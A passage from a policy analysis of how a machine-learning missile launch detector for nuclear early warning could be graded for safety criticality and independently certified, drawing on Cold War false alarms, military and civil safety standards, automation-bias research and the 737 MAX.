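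Nobody can write an equally precise rule against misreading sensor data. GAO made a similar distinction, calling the 1979 and 1980 computer failures preventable but warning that sensors could give false indications again because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". In October 1979, for example, an American radar had mistaken a falling rocket body for a missile launch.

A learned detector that mistook glare for a plume would repeat the error of 1983, even if its hardware worked and it ran the approved weights. Nothing suggests that Oko used a trained model, so the 1983 alarm is not evidence that conventional software is safer. Oko's engineers could presumably have read every rule in the program and still not have thought of that reflection. A learned detector might have done better if its training data had included similar glare, though a new satellite system would have had few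 examples. Conventional software has a clearer advantage after such an error, because engineers can add one rule for the new glare, whereas retraining a network could change its outputs on unrelated scenes.

### What GAO found in NORAD's software

The false alarms drew attention to wider problems with the 427M system, which GAO had been reviewing since 1978. The system had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. In 1975 eight contractors were working on it under four Air Force contract offices. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Air Force had required NORAD to use standard military computers that were not designed to process data as it arrived. Adapting their software to do this took nearly a quarter of NORAD's software resources, and NORAD had to postpone 49 requirements for missile warning. GAO blamed these decisions for the system's delays, but not for the false alarms.

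In *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, the head of GAO, Bowsher (1985), told Congress that NORAD's computers and those at the other three main command centres did not process data identically, so they could reach different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had recognised this problem in 1980, but about half of the differences remained five years later. The differences were unplanned, unlike the deliberate diversity that nuclear regulators want, and they would have made test results from one centre weak evidence about another.

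The other problem was that the 427M software did not keep its functions separate, which made it very difficult to change. The IT Law Wiki, summarising a GAO report from 1986, describes the design as "highly integrated and complex". Under IEC 61508's rule on separation, developers of such a system would have to treat all its software as safety-related. Anyone who added a learned detector would have to show that it hadn't disturbed any other function.

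NORAD fixed the specific faults quickly. The test centre began limited operation in September 1980, and the message checks were in place by October. NORAD later added backup equipment that could bypass the 427M system if the communications computers failed. An Air Force officer wrote in *Defensive Watch* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1985) that the computers had "performed flawlessly" since a thorough test in November 1980. Seven months after that article, Bowsher testified that "false events have not stopped". He and the officer may have been counting different things, since Bowsher didn't give the causes of the later events.

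The deeper problems lasted much longer. The Pentagon had told Congress in 1982 that it would replace the warning computers by 1987, but by 1985 the date had slipped to 1992 at the earliest. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) found that no phase of the five modernisation programmes was in operation after almost eight years of work. It recommended giving one manager responsibility for the whole system, from requirements to maintenance. The Air Force appointed an executive manager, but GAO noted that no one below the Chief of Staff had full authority over the programme. In 1991 GAO found that the Air Force was postponing some requirements to stay within its near-term budget and schedule, and had understated the cost by at least $360 million.

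### Three alarms among thousands of alerts

Three publicised alarms can't provide a failure rate, and they may not be typical. Hart and Goldwater report that American command posts held 3,703 routine conferences and 147 about possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980. Only four events in that period led to the next level of conference, including the two American alarms described here.

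The routine conferences all resulted from something the sensors had detected or from changes to the sensors. NORAD estimated that its computers and communications equipment sent false information only two or three times a year, though it had kept no records of this before June 1980. The famous American cases therefore probably make computer faults seem more common, relative to ambiguous sensor data, than they were. The conference totals include real launches that threatened nobody, so they aren't counts of false alarms.

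The Soviet record is even sparser. Podvig notes that almost no official documents exist, so most information comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He also considers the danger in 1983 "somewhat exaggerated", because Soviet procedures did not call for a launch in response to such an alarm alone.

No attack took place in any of the three cases, so they can't show how well the standards would prevent a missed attack. They also can't show whether the changes that made false alarms less likely made a real attack easier to miss.

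## Assigning a criticality level when software advises and people decide

People caught the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 before anyone launched a weapon. If an assessor expects officers to catch a learned detector's mistakes too, they can treat the detector as an aid and ask for modest evidence. But an assessor who expects officers to believe the detector even when it is wrong has to treat it almost as if it made the decision.

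### No safe state

A reactor can shut down and a weapon can be made safe, but a missile detector that can't interpret an image has no such *safe state*. It has three options, and all of them are dangerous:

- It can report a launch, which might help to start a nuclear war.
- It can stay silent, which might leave leaders unaware of a real attack.
- It can report that it doesn't know, which leaves commanders partly blind, perhaps during a crisis.

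Reporting uncertainty is the closest thing to a safe state, and the warning system already has a similar practice for equipment. Hayes describes a 2011 STRATCOM instruction that required theatre warning sites to report any loss of capability they expected to last more than two minutes. But when a neural network misclassifies a plume as glare, there is no outage to report.

The harm from a false alarm or a missed attack depends partly on nuclear policy. If leaders always waited for warheads to explode before responding, a false alarm would be much less dangerous. The United States keeps the option of launching its land-based missiles before an attack destroys them, so a cautious assessor would treat both errors as catastrophic.

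### Three readings of one detector

The Pentagon's general safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, has a method for grading software that advises people. The edition dates from 2012, and its current version, the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), includes one set of changes. In a conference presentation also titled *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and might recommend a new edition. A U.S. Air Force supplement from May 2026 still uses the 2023 version.

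The standard's highest severity category, "catastrophic", starts at one death or $10 million in losses, so a fatal workshop accident and a nuclear war are in the same category. The standard doesn't rely on failure probabilities for software, so the grade depends on severity and on how much control the software has. Engineers choose one of five control categories and combine it with the severity category to look up a *software criticality index*, where 1 is the strictest.

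A launch detector could plausibly fit three of the categories:

| How the assessor sees the detector's output | Control category | Criticality index | Required work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information that someone must act on immediately | 2 | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
| One of several independent sources for a critical decision | 3 | 2 | The same, without analysis of the code |
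| Supporting information that doesn't require action | 4 | 3 | The same, without analysis of the design or code |

Category 2 covers displays that require an operator to take a "predetermined action" immediately. The case for assigning it is that some responses to a warning are planned in advance. During the false alarm of 3 June 1980, for example, American bomber crews started their engines. The definition fits that response much better than it fits the President's decision.

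Dual phenomenology supports assigning the detector to category 3, but that category requires several independent safeguards for each hazard, in both detection and display. A conventional radar channel could be one of them. If a single network fused the infrared and radar data, the case for category 3 would be much weaker. The case is also weak in the first minutes of flight, before any radar can detect the missile.

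Category 4 is the hardest to defend for an attack warning, which is more than supporting information. The category covers information of a "safety-related" nature, a term that *MIL-STD-882E* reserves for marginal or negligible harm. A contractor could still cite the standard's table, which gives a criticality index for category 4 software with catastrophic effects. An index of 2 is reasonable for a detector backed by an independent radar channel, and 1 for a detector whose report alone triggers action.

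The choice matters more for a network than for conventional software. Moving from index 1 to index 2 removes code analysis, which reveals little about a network. Moving to index 3 also removes design analysis, leaving only analysis of requirements and architecture, plus testing, much like Level D of DO-178C. A contractor who can't explain a network's behaviour therefore has a strong reason to call its output supporting information.

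A high grade wouldn't necessarily keep the network out of service. If developers leave out work required at index 1, the programme manager can either pay for it or ask a more senior authority to accept a high risk. The military can also approve its own versions of the tables. The Space and Missile Systems Center's *Tailoring for MIL-STD-882E Including SMC Safety Requirements* (2019) adapted the standard for the Center, which bought the Air Force's satellites at the time.

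The definition of a *mishap* leaves another loophole, because it refers to *unintentional* death or damage. An enemy attack is intentional, so a programme office might argue that missing one is a failure of performance rather than safety. An authority using the standard for missile warning would have to rule out that argument in writing.

### How other industries grade advice

Two warning systems on airliners are useful comparisons. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The FAA's *AC 20-151C* (2017) classifies giving a wrong instruction, or failing to give a necessary one, as a hazardous failure, so developers must build the software to design assurance Level B. The terrain warning system alerts pilots who are about to fly into the ground. EASA's *CS ACNS.E.TAWS.040 Integrity* (2022) classifies false alerts,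 misleading displays and unannounced loss of the system as major failures, which corresponds to Level C, and announced loss as minor. The FAA's equipment standard, *TSO-C151c* (2012), grades terrain warnings the same way.

A mid-air collision or a crash into a mountain would normally be catastrophic, which corresponds to Level A. The two systems probably have lower levels because there are other protections, including air traffic control and the pilots' own navigation. The collision-warning software may have the higher level of the two because pilots are expected to follow its instructions within seconds.

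The difference matters for a learned launch detector because the aviation industry's draft standard for machine learning stops at Level C. TCAS II is the better comparison in one respect, since both wrong and missing advice can be deadly. But pilots are trained to follow its instructions promptly, whereas warning officers are trained to question a report. TCAS II's avoidance logic is also published down to pseudocode, and the FAA expects every manufacturer to implement it exactly, an advantage no learned detector can match.

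Nuclear regulators also consider what operators will do with information. Under the NRC's *Guidance on Application of Regulatory Guide 1.97* (2015), a draft for reviewers, no single failure should deprive operators of the most important information they need after an accident. The staff would accept a less rigorous instrument for measuring the water level in certain sumps if it met several conditions, including that it doesn't start a safety system or alert the operator to start one. An attack warning would fail a similar condition because its purpose is to prompt people to act.

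A newer standard, IEC 63435, directly addresses software that supports nuclear operators. According to iTeh Standards' *Nuclear facilities*, it requires developers to analyse human reliability and response times, and to consider what happens if the software stops working.

EASA's 2024 concept paper separately classifies AI by its relationship with the user. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 works with a person as part of a team, and Level 3 has more independence. A detector that only informs officers would probably be Level 1. Its design assurance level would still depend on the effect of a failure, so a contractor could truthfully call a detector "Level 1 AI" even if its errors were catastrophic.

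### A number for human judgement

In the process industry, engineers can count an operator's response as a numerical reduction in risk. They typically assume that an operator will fail to take the right action once in every ten demands, according to *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the HSE. With exceptional care over alarm design, training and monitoring, they might claim one failure in 100. The HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats an alarm as part of a safety instrumented system if a company claims that the alarm and operator together reduce risk by more than a factor of ten.

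Such a credit would greatly relax the requirements for a detector. The weakest IEC 61508 level for continuous functions, SIL 1, allows one false alarm every 11.4 years. If officers caught nine in ten of the detector's false alarms, the detector could raise one every 14 months and the whole system would still meet that limit. If they caught 99 in 100, it could raise one every six weeks.

But the HSE's figures are for operators responding to a real problem, such as an overfilling tank. Officers who receive a false attack warning have to decide there is no problem, which is a different skill. The guidance also calls for a response that is simple, obvious and always the same, and no such response exists for an ambiguous launch report.

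The credit doesn't apply to missed attacks if the detector is the only source of warning, because officers would have no alarm to respond to. They can catch a miss only if another sensor or a conventional detector reports the missile.

### One satellite, two kinds of warning

The same infrared satellites serve two groups of users with different tolerances for error. Strategic warning alerts national leaders to attacks on North America, and STRATCOM's instruction says it leaves "little room for error". Theatre warning alerts forces in the field to shorter-range missiles, which can arrive within minutes. Theatre commanders therefore use what the instruction calls "assured" warning. Hayes explains that they accept more false reports to get warnings sooner.

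A learned detector could serve both groups with different thresholds. Suppose, to use invented figures, that it gives a faint spot a score of 0.6. Troops would get a warning immediately if the theatre threshold were 0.4, but the system would wait for more images before issuing a strategic warning if that threshold were 0.8. Both warnings would depend on the same weights, so developers would have to build the network to the stricter of the two criticality levels. Only the software that applies the thresholds and sends the messages could have separate levels.

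*MIL-STD-882E* might grade strategic warning less strictly than theatre warning, even though strategic warning could contribute to a nuclear war. The standard rates the severity of both uses as catastrophic, because a missed theatre missile could also kill soldiers. Troops who hear a theatre warning take cover at once, which suggests control category 2 and a criticality index of 1. Strategic warning has radar confirmation and several layers of review, which suggests category 3 and an index of 2.

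Keeping the two networks apart doesn't fully solve this. The theatre system isn't part of ITW/AA, but the two share sensors and ground equipment, so a fault in those could affect both. STRATCOM's instruction also counts putting a missile in the wrong category as an error, because the category determines what commanders do next. An assessor would need to check whether a false theatre report could reach strategic users and be mistaken for independent confirmation.

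### What people do with automated advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of checking other information. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured it in eighty students doing a simulated flying task that included watching gauges. Half had a computer aid that alerted them when something needed attention. They knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges were always right.

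When the aid failed to mention a problem, students using it missed the problem 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time. If warning officers accepted false alarms at that rate, their review would cut false alarms by a factor of about 1.5, far less than the factor of ten that the HSE considers typical for alarm response.

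Students in a laboratory are a poor substitute for trained officers, but adding people or experience doesn't reliably prevent automation bias. In *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss problems and follow bad advice. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow bad advice, but didn't reduce the number of problems they missed.

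More recent work has found similar effects with modern AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the advice in three cases contained deliberate errors. All the doctors had received training in AI and could ignore the chatbot, just as an officer could ignore a detector. Those given the faulty advice still scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the others.

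Familiarity with AI can also change how people use it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust its advice, while those with a little more tended to rely on it too much. The effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public making decisions without real consequences, so the study is better evidence about attitudes than about decisions in a warning centre.

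### The Patriot shootdowns

Two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show how these problems can arise in combat. The Patriot air defence system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and can fire automatically or on an operator's command.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile designed to attack radars. Britain's Ministry of Defence found in its 2004 inquiry that the classification criteria were too broad and that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and lacked full access to the wider air picture. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

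On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. The system had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Commanders ordered the launchers made ready, and the battery fired because it was in automatic mode.

The US Defense Science Board's report on Patriot's performance (2005) noted that operators had been trained to trust the software, and that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles. Suppose a classifier detected all nine missiles but misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile. It would produce about four false alarms, so nearly a third of its missile reports would be wrong. A classifier that is very accurate on each object can therefore still give operators poor advice.

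The comparison with strategic warning has limits. Patriot crews controlled weapons directly and believed they might be seconds from being hit, while missile warning officers have more time and no launch controls. Patriot also did not use a modern learned detector. But in both Patriot cases, a person had a decision to make and did not correct the classification.

### The case for trusting the warning crews

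The record of missile warning is much better. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 threat conferences in 1979 and 1980, none of which concluded that an attack was under way. If each conference had been an independent test of the officers' judgement, then by the rule of three their chance of wrongly declaring an attack would be at most about 2 percent, which would justify a credit of about 50.

This figure is generous, because some of the conferences concerned real launches that were easy to recognise as harmless. The conferences also took place in peacetime, when officers had good reason to expect a false alarm. Every past warning of a missile attack on North America has been false, which encourages scepticism but could also lead officers to dismiss a real attack.

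Procedures provide another filter. Hayes describes a rule under which theatre operators had to take two separate actions before releasing a missile report. The warning centre then used all available information to decide whether the report was real. But the rule was meant to prevent accidental releases, and an operator who believes a false report can take both actions. A site commander could also reduce the requirement to one action in a crisis. An assessor who gives credit for such procedures should therefore base that credit on the wartime version.

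In the successful cases, people could also check the alarm against information that had not passed through the faulty part of the system. In 1979 officers had data straight from the sensors, and in 1983 the duty officer had a visual image. A learned detector could preserve that protection if officers also saw raw images, a conventional detector's output and a separate radar track. The detector would weaken it by combining everything into one "confidence-scored alert" if officers had no time to look further.

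Instead of assuming the credit, an authority could measure it by inserting realistic false reports into exercises on an isolated system, without telling the officers which reports were false, and counting how many they accepted. If they rejected 30 out of 30, the rule of three would support a credit of ten. A credit of 100 would take about 300 false reports, all rejected. The exercises should also include realistic simulated attacks, because a crew that rejected every report would get a perfect score on false alarms.

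### Human control in law and policy

Congress's policy on AI and nuclear weapons, in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, focuses on what happens after a warning. It states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" about using nuclear weapons. The section also mentions the functioning of weapons and the validation of messages from commanders. It doesn't mention missile warning, and a detector operates before there is a presidential decision to execute.

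The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review went further and, like STRATCOM's 2025 policy, promised to keep a person involved in informing such decisions as well as executing them. That should cover missile warning, although neither policy sets a technical standard for it. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement didn't address the information behind that decision.

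None of these commitments specifies what the person has to be able to check. An officer who forwards every report from a detector is involved in the process, but that gives an assessor no reason to lower the detector's criticality level. The assessor would have a reason if the officer compared each report with the raw images and an independent radar track.

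## Who would certify missile warning software

A certifier would have to set a learned detector's criticality level, decide how much to count on its crews to catch its errors, and reject the detector if the evidence was inadequate. Civil aviation and nuclear power have regulators for this. In American missile warning, as far as public documents show, the organisations that approve new software also buy it, run it or rely on it.

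### Approval and change control in 2011

Hayes describes how STRATCOM's 2011 instruction divided the work. A Missile Warning Functional Manager's Office kept "strict control" of the warning system's design and procedures through operations review boards and configuration control boards. Another STRATCOM office, J65, certified satellite data for use in ITW/AA.

Operators of a second infrared payload for satellites in a highly elliptical orbit could send launch reports through ITW/AA only after STRATCOM certified the payload in August 2009, as Wade explains in *USSTRATCOM accepts America’s newest missile warning payload*. STRATCOM accepted the first geostationary satellite in the same series after a trial period that began in 2012, when operators first fed its live data into the operational networks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inching Closer to Real-World Operations*.

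STRATCOM and NORAD also issued matching instructions in 2011 on mission integrity, change control and test control for ITW/AA. Neither text seems to be public, but the 21st Space Wing's *Operations Maintenance Scheduling* (2017) cites both and describes how the wing's warning radars scheduled tests. Anyone planning a major test had to send each site a worksheet covering the procedures, equipment and configuration at least six weeks ahead. If the testers hadn't contacted the site an hour before the start, the site cancelled the test. The site also had to ask its command centre for approval 30 minutes before any scheduled activity, and again five minutes before.

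Such rules guard against a repeat of November 1979, when simulated data reached live displays. The risk remained in 2017, because one radar squadron in North Dakota was allowed to play a simulated mass raid every other Wednesday. But the wing's rules cover when and how people test, so a learned detector could comply with all of them without anyone checking how often it misses a missile.

### What has replaced it

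The Space Force, formed in December 2019, took over the warning satellites and radars from the Air Force. U.S. Space Command, which directs military operations in space, is now responsible for missile warning. According to U.S. Space Command's *USSPACECOM Assumes Missile Defense Mission* (2023), STRATCOM and NORAD kept the job of integrated warning and attack assessment.

Public rules since then mostly cover *operational acceptance*, when the operators agree to take a system from the organisation that bought it. An instruction from the U.S. Space Force (2023) replaced the Air Force's 2016 version, and Space Operations Command's *Combat Force Proponent* (2025) added a process for new capabilities and significant upgrades.

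Recent approvals follow this pattern. In 2022 Space Operations Command accepted a new missile warning satellite and presented it to Space Command (Space Operations Command, *Newest missile warning satellite accepted for operations*, 2022). Two years later the operators took control of a new release of satellite ground software from the buyers (Cooper, *Space Operations Command Takes Control of SBIRS Baseline Release Initiative*, 2024). In 2025 a single squadron accepted the FORGE processing software. Space Operations Command mentioned no STRATCOM certificate when it announced the satellite and FORGE acceptances.

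| Decision | Earlier arrangement | Latest public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether operators accept a new system | Air Force Space Command's 2016 process | Space Force instructions from 2023 and 2025 |
| Whether its data may enter ITW/AA | STRATCOM's J65 office | No named successor, though STRATCOM and NORAD kept the mission in 2023 |
| How to control changes and tests | STRATCOM's boards, with matching STRATCOM and NORAD instructions | The 2011 instructions, which a radar wing still cited in 2017 |

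STRATCOM and NORAD probably still certify data for ITW/AA in some form, because they depend on it and nobody has announced an end to the requirement. Outsiders can't tell which office does the certifying or whether it has criteria for trained models.

Operators can also accept a system before all the work is finished. Combat Forces Command's *HQ CFC Guidance Memorandum to SPFI 13-604_SPOCSUP, System Acceptance* (2026) sets rules for opening, tracking and closing "liens" on acceptance decisions. A lien appears to be a condition that stays open after acceptance. For a learned detector, it might be a promise to collect more test data over snow while the detector is in use.

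Because systems are accepted one at a time, the squadron that accepts infrared software can judge only part of the warning function. Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022) states that the infrared satellites "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning". An IEC 61508 safety integrity level, however, would apply to the whole function. NORAD and STRATCOM are the only organisations in the public record with responsibility for all of it.

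### Builders and operators move closer

The Space Force has been bringing operators and developers together. Since July 2025, it has paired its operating units with new acquisition units for the same missions, according to DefenseScoop (2025). This approach has succeeded with ATLAS, a delayed program for tracking objects in space. ATLAS moved to an operating unit in 2024 so that its users could work with the developers, and it received operational acceptance the following year.

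Operators who help build software find problems earlier, but they also have a stake in its success. The squadron that accepted FORGE's software is also a developer. Its mission directive assigns it to create new uses for infrared data and to employ "experimental solutions" for detecting emerging threats. This role makes the squadron well placed to judge whether a detector is useful, but less well placed to reject one.

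### Five certifying bodies

The FAA is legally separate from airlines and manufacturers, and an aircraft design can't enter service without its approval. EASA has the same power in Europe. The FAA is less independent of the ground systems its air traffic controllers use, because it both runs them and oversees their safety. Missile warning ground stations are more like those systems than like an airliner.

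The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors that other organizations own. In January 2022 it rejected an application from the reactor company Oklo because Oklo hadn't supplied enough information about possible accidents, and the NRC published its reasons.

Under the U.S. Air Force instruction, the Air Force Safety Center is the service's "independent agency" for nuclear safety design certification. It is independent of the weapon programmes, but its head reports to the Air Force's top general. It also gets technical support from the Nuclear Weapons Center, which manages weapon programmes and signs the letter that completes certification.

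The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, has a legal right to the data it needs and reports to Congress as well as to the Defense Secretary. For major weapons, the Pentagon must wait for the office's report before starting full production, but it can go ahead even if the report is damning. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 46 people, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support.

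Britain's Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator (DNSR) oversees naval reactors and nuclear weapons where the law exempts the armed forces from civilian licensing. It is part of the Ministry of Defence but outside the chain of command of the people it regulates. Its remit doesn't cover the missile warning radar at Fylingdales in Yorkshire.

| Body | Legally separate from the operator | Can refuse | Access to data | Technical staff | Published reasons |
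|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | Yes, except for air traffic control | Yes | Broad, but often through the manufacturer | Large, with much work delegated to industry | Special conditions, but little of the evidence |
| NRC | Yes | Yes | Broad, including inspections | Reactor specialists | Usually detailed |
| Air Force Safety Center | No | Yes, on nuclear safety design | Inside the service | Weapon safety specialists, with outside support | No |
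| DOT&E | No | No | Broad, by law | About half its former size | Annual report, with some findings restricted |
| DNSR | No | Yes | Inside the ministry | Nuclear specialists, in short supply | Annual reports until 2017 |

None of the bodies in the table is both separate from the military and experienced with classified infrared data. The FAA and NRC would be the hardest for a military commander to overrule, but neither has any knowledge of missile plumes. The Safety Center has the most suitable methods, including independent checkers who keep their tests secret, but its rules apparently don't cover warning software.

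### Checks from outside

It would be wrong to say that nobody outside the operating commands examines missile warning. Several bodies do:

- GAO reviews the cost, schedule and management of warning programmes for Congress, and has examined NORAD's computers.
- DOT&E sits outside the Space Force, though inside the Pentagon, and has reported on the infrared satellites.
- Canada has a voice through NORAD, whose instruction covers changes to ITW/AA. No public text gives Canada a veto over a new detector.

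None of these bodies is publicly known to be able to stop a detector from entering service. No public document assigns an outside body to set the detector's criticality level, its tolerable rates of false alarms and missed attacks, or the test data it must pass, or to approve each retrained version. A secret directive could assign some of this work, but a critic would be right to say, on the public evidence, that no independent authority can refuse a warning system.

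### The Boeing 737 MAX

Creating a regulator wouldn't be enough, because a regulator with full formal powers can still miss a dangerous design. The Federal Aviation Administration certified the 737 MAX, which had a program called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

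The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. About 1,500 of them did such work, overseen by an FAA office of a few dozen people. Late in development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA officials didn't know. The House transportation committee's 2020 report also criticised the assumption that pilots would react to a malfunction within four seconds. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

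MCAS was conventional software, and it did what its specification required. The same kind of oversight could let a learned detector go wrong. Its developers might retrain it after the review, or base part of their safety argument on officers' judgement that nobody had measured. An assessor who relied on the contractor's account of the training data might not notice either problem.

After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, foreign regulators limited the damage by grounding the aircraft before the FAA did. China acted on 11 March 2019, EASA on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. Missile warning software would lack this safeguard because no foreign regulator oversees it.

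### Pressure on the NRC

The FAA had grown too close to a manufacturer, but the NRC's recent troubles come from the government. In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their major rules for White House review. In May he ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and not to revisit risks that the Energy or Defense Department had already addressed when testing a design. In June he dismissed one of the NRC's five commissioners without alleging misconduct.

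NRC staff can now observe the Energy and Defense departments' reactor safety reviews, ask questions and submit comments (Camacho, 2026, *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews*). Opponents of the change worry that the NRC won't be able to double-check the departments' conclusions. Brooke Poole Clark, a former NRC general counsel, answered that the agency's own licensing process remains in place.

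An outside certifier for missile warning would be more exposed to presidential pressure than the NRC, because the President commands the forces that run the warning system and could probably also choose or dismiss the certifiers. Fixed terms and a duty to report directly to Congress when they refuse certification would help, but the NRC's commissioners had fixed terms and were still exposed to pressure.

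### Proposals for outside review

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes a standard way to assess AI before it enters nuclear command systems. DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), STRATCOM, the National Nuclear Security Administration and two Pentagon policy offices would write the framework, and the Pentagon's AI office and STRATCOM would apply it.

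Assessors would test how often a model produces confident falsehoods, using data close to what it would process in service. Confident falsehoods are mainly a concern with chatbots, but a missile detector that gives glare a score of 0.99 needs much the same test. Assessors would also watch operators use the model while tired, distracted or under pressure, and let a team attack both the model and its users. The operator tests would supply the evidence that is missing when a contractor claims credit for human review.

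The memo is weaker on independent approval. STRATCOM would help write the framework, apply it and use the resulting system, without needing an outside body's approval. The memo also recommends that DARPA and the AI office join the Nuclear Weapons Council, a group of senior officials who coordinate warheads with the missiles and aircraft that carry them. This would give the council more technical knowledge, but a warning satellite is neither a warhead nor a delivery system, so the council might never discuss one.

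Congress has already created a stronger form of oversight for another secret part of the nuclear programme, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has reviewed safety at the Energy Department's weapons plants since 1988. The board is independent of the department, and its staff hold security clearances. The Energy Secretary has to respond publicly to its recommendations, but the board can't close a plant. A similar board for warning software could hold the hidden test recordings and report to Congress whenever a commander fielded a detector against its advice.

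### Secrecy, staff, delay and readiness

Secrecy is a serious objection to publishing the reasons for a certification decision. If a published finding showed that a detector misses launches through twilight cloud, an opponent would know when to attack. When the Nautilus Institute, which Hayes directs, requested a different instruction, STRATCOM took two years to reply and withheld even some unclassified passages, on the "mosaic" theory that together they would reveal something classified. But secrecy is a much weaker objection to outside review, since GAO and the safety board both handle classified material. A certifier could publish its decision and the rules it applied, and give the evidence only to cleared members of Congress.

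Finding the staff would be harder, because an assessor would need to understand machine learning, infrared sensors and nuclear command, and hold the right clearances. DNSR's reports repeatedly warned of a shortage of qualified nuclear staff, even though its field is much older. The operators also own the best data. Under one recent commander, the Missile Warning Center processed more than 7,700 missile events and 190 space launches, according to DVIDS's *Missile Warning Center Passes the Watch in Change of Command Ceremony*. Many of the missile events came from the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, so they would probably be more useful for testing theatre warning than warning of an attack on North America. An outside body would still need recordings of these events and the right to choose its own sample.

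Outside review would also take time. Space Operations Command accepted the satellite in February 2022, almost nine months after launch, even with the builder, buyer and operator all working on the checks. If a new board took three months to review each software release, a programme that delivered monthly would soon have a backlog. The board could reserve full reviews for retrained models and changed thresholds, and let routine updates through if every score on a large archive stayed the same.

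Commanders have the strongest objection to letting a certifier block software releases, because they are responsible for the warning system at all times. The ground software that the operators took over in 2024 replaced obsolete hardware and made security updates easier. A certifier who blocked such a release might leave the system open to failure or attack, and would not be on duty when it happened. Refusing to certify an airliner is safe because it can stay on the ground, but a warning system has to keep running with or without the new software. A commander therefore needs the power to override a refusal in an emergency. To keep overrides from becoming routine, each could expire after a fixed period, say 30 days, unless a more senior official renewed it in writing.

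### Russia and China

Almost nothing comparable is public about Russia or China. No public document identifies who approves warning software in either country today, what evidence they ask for, or whether anyone can refuse approval. Even the findings of the Soviet commission on the 1983 false alarm are known mostly from secondhand accounts.

The United States has an interest in who certifies other countries' missile warning software, because a false alarm in Russia or China could be as dangerous to Americans as one in the United States. Hayes proposes that nuclear-armed states begin to share their warning procedures. They would first have to agree on terms, since he finds that the United States lacks a common vocabulary for early warning with its adversaries and, in many respects, even with its allies.
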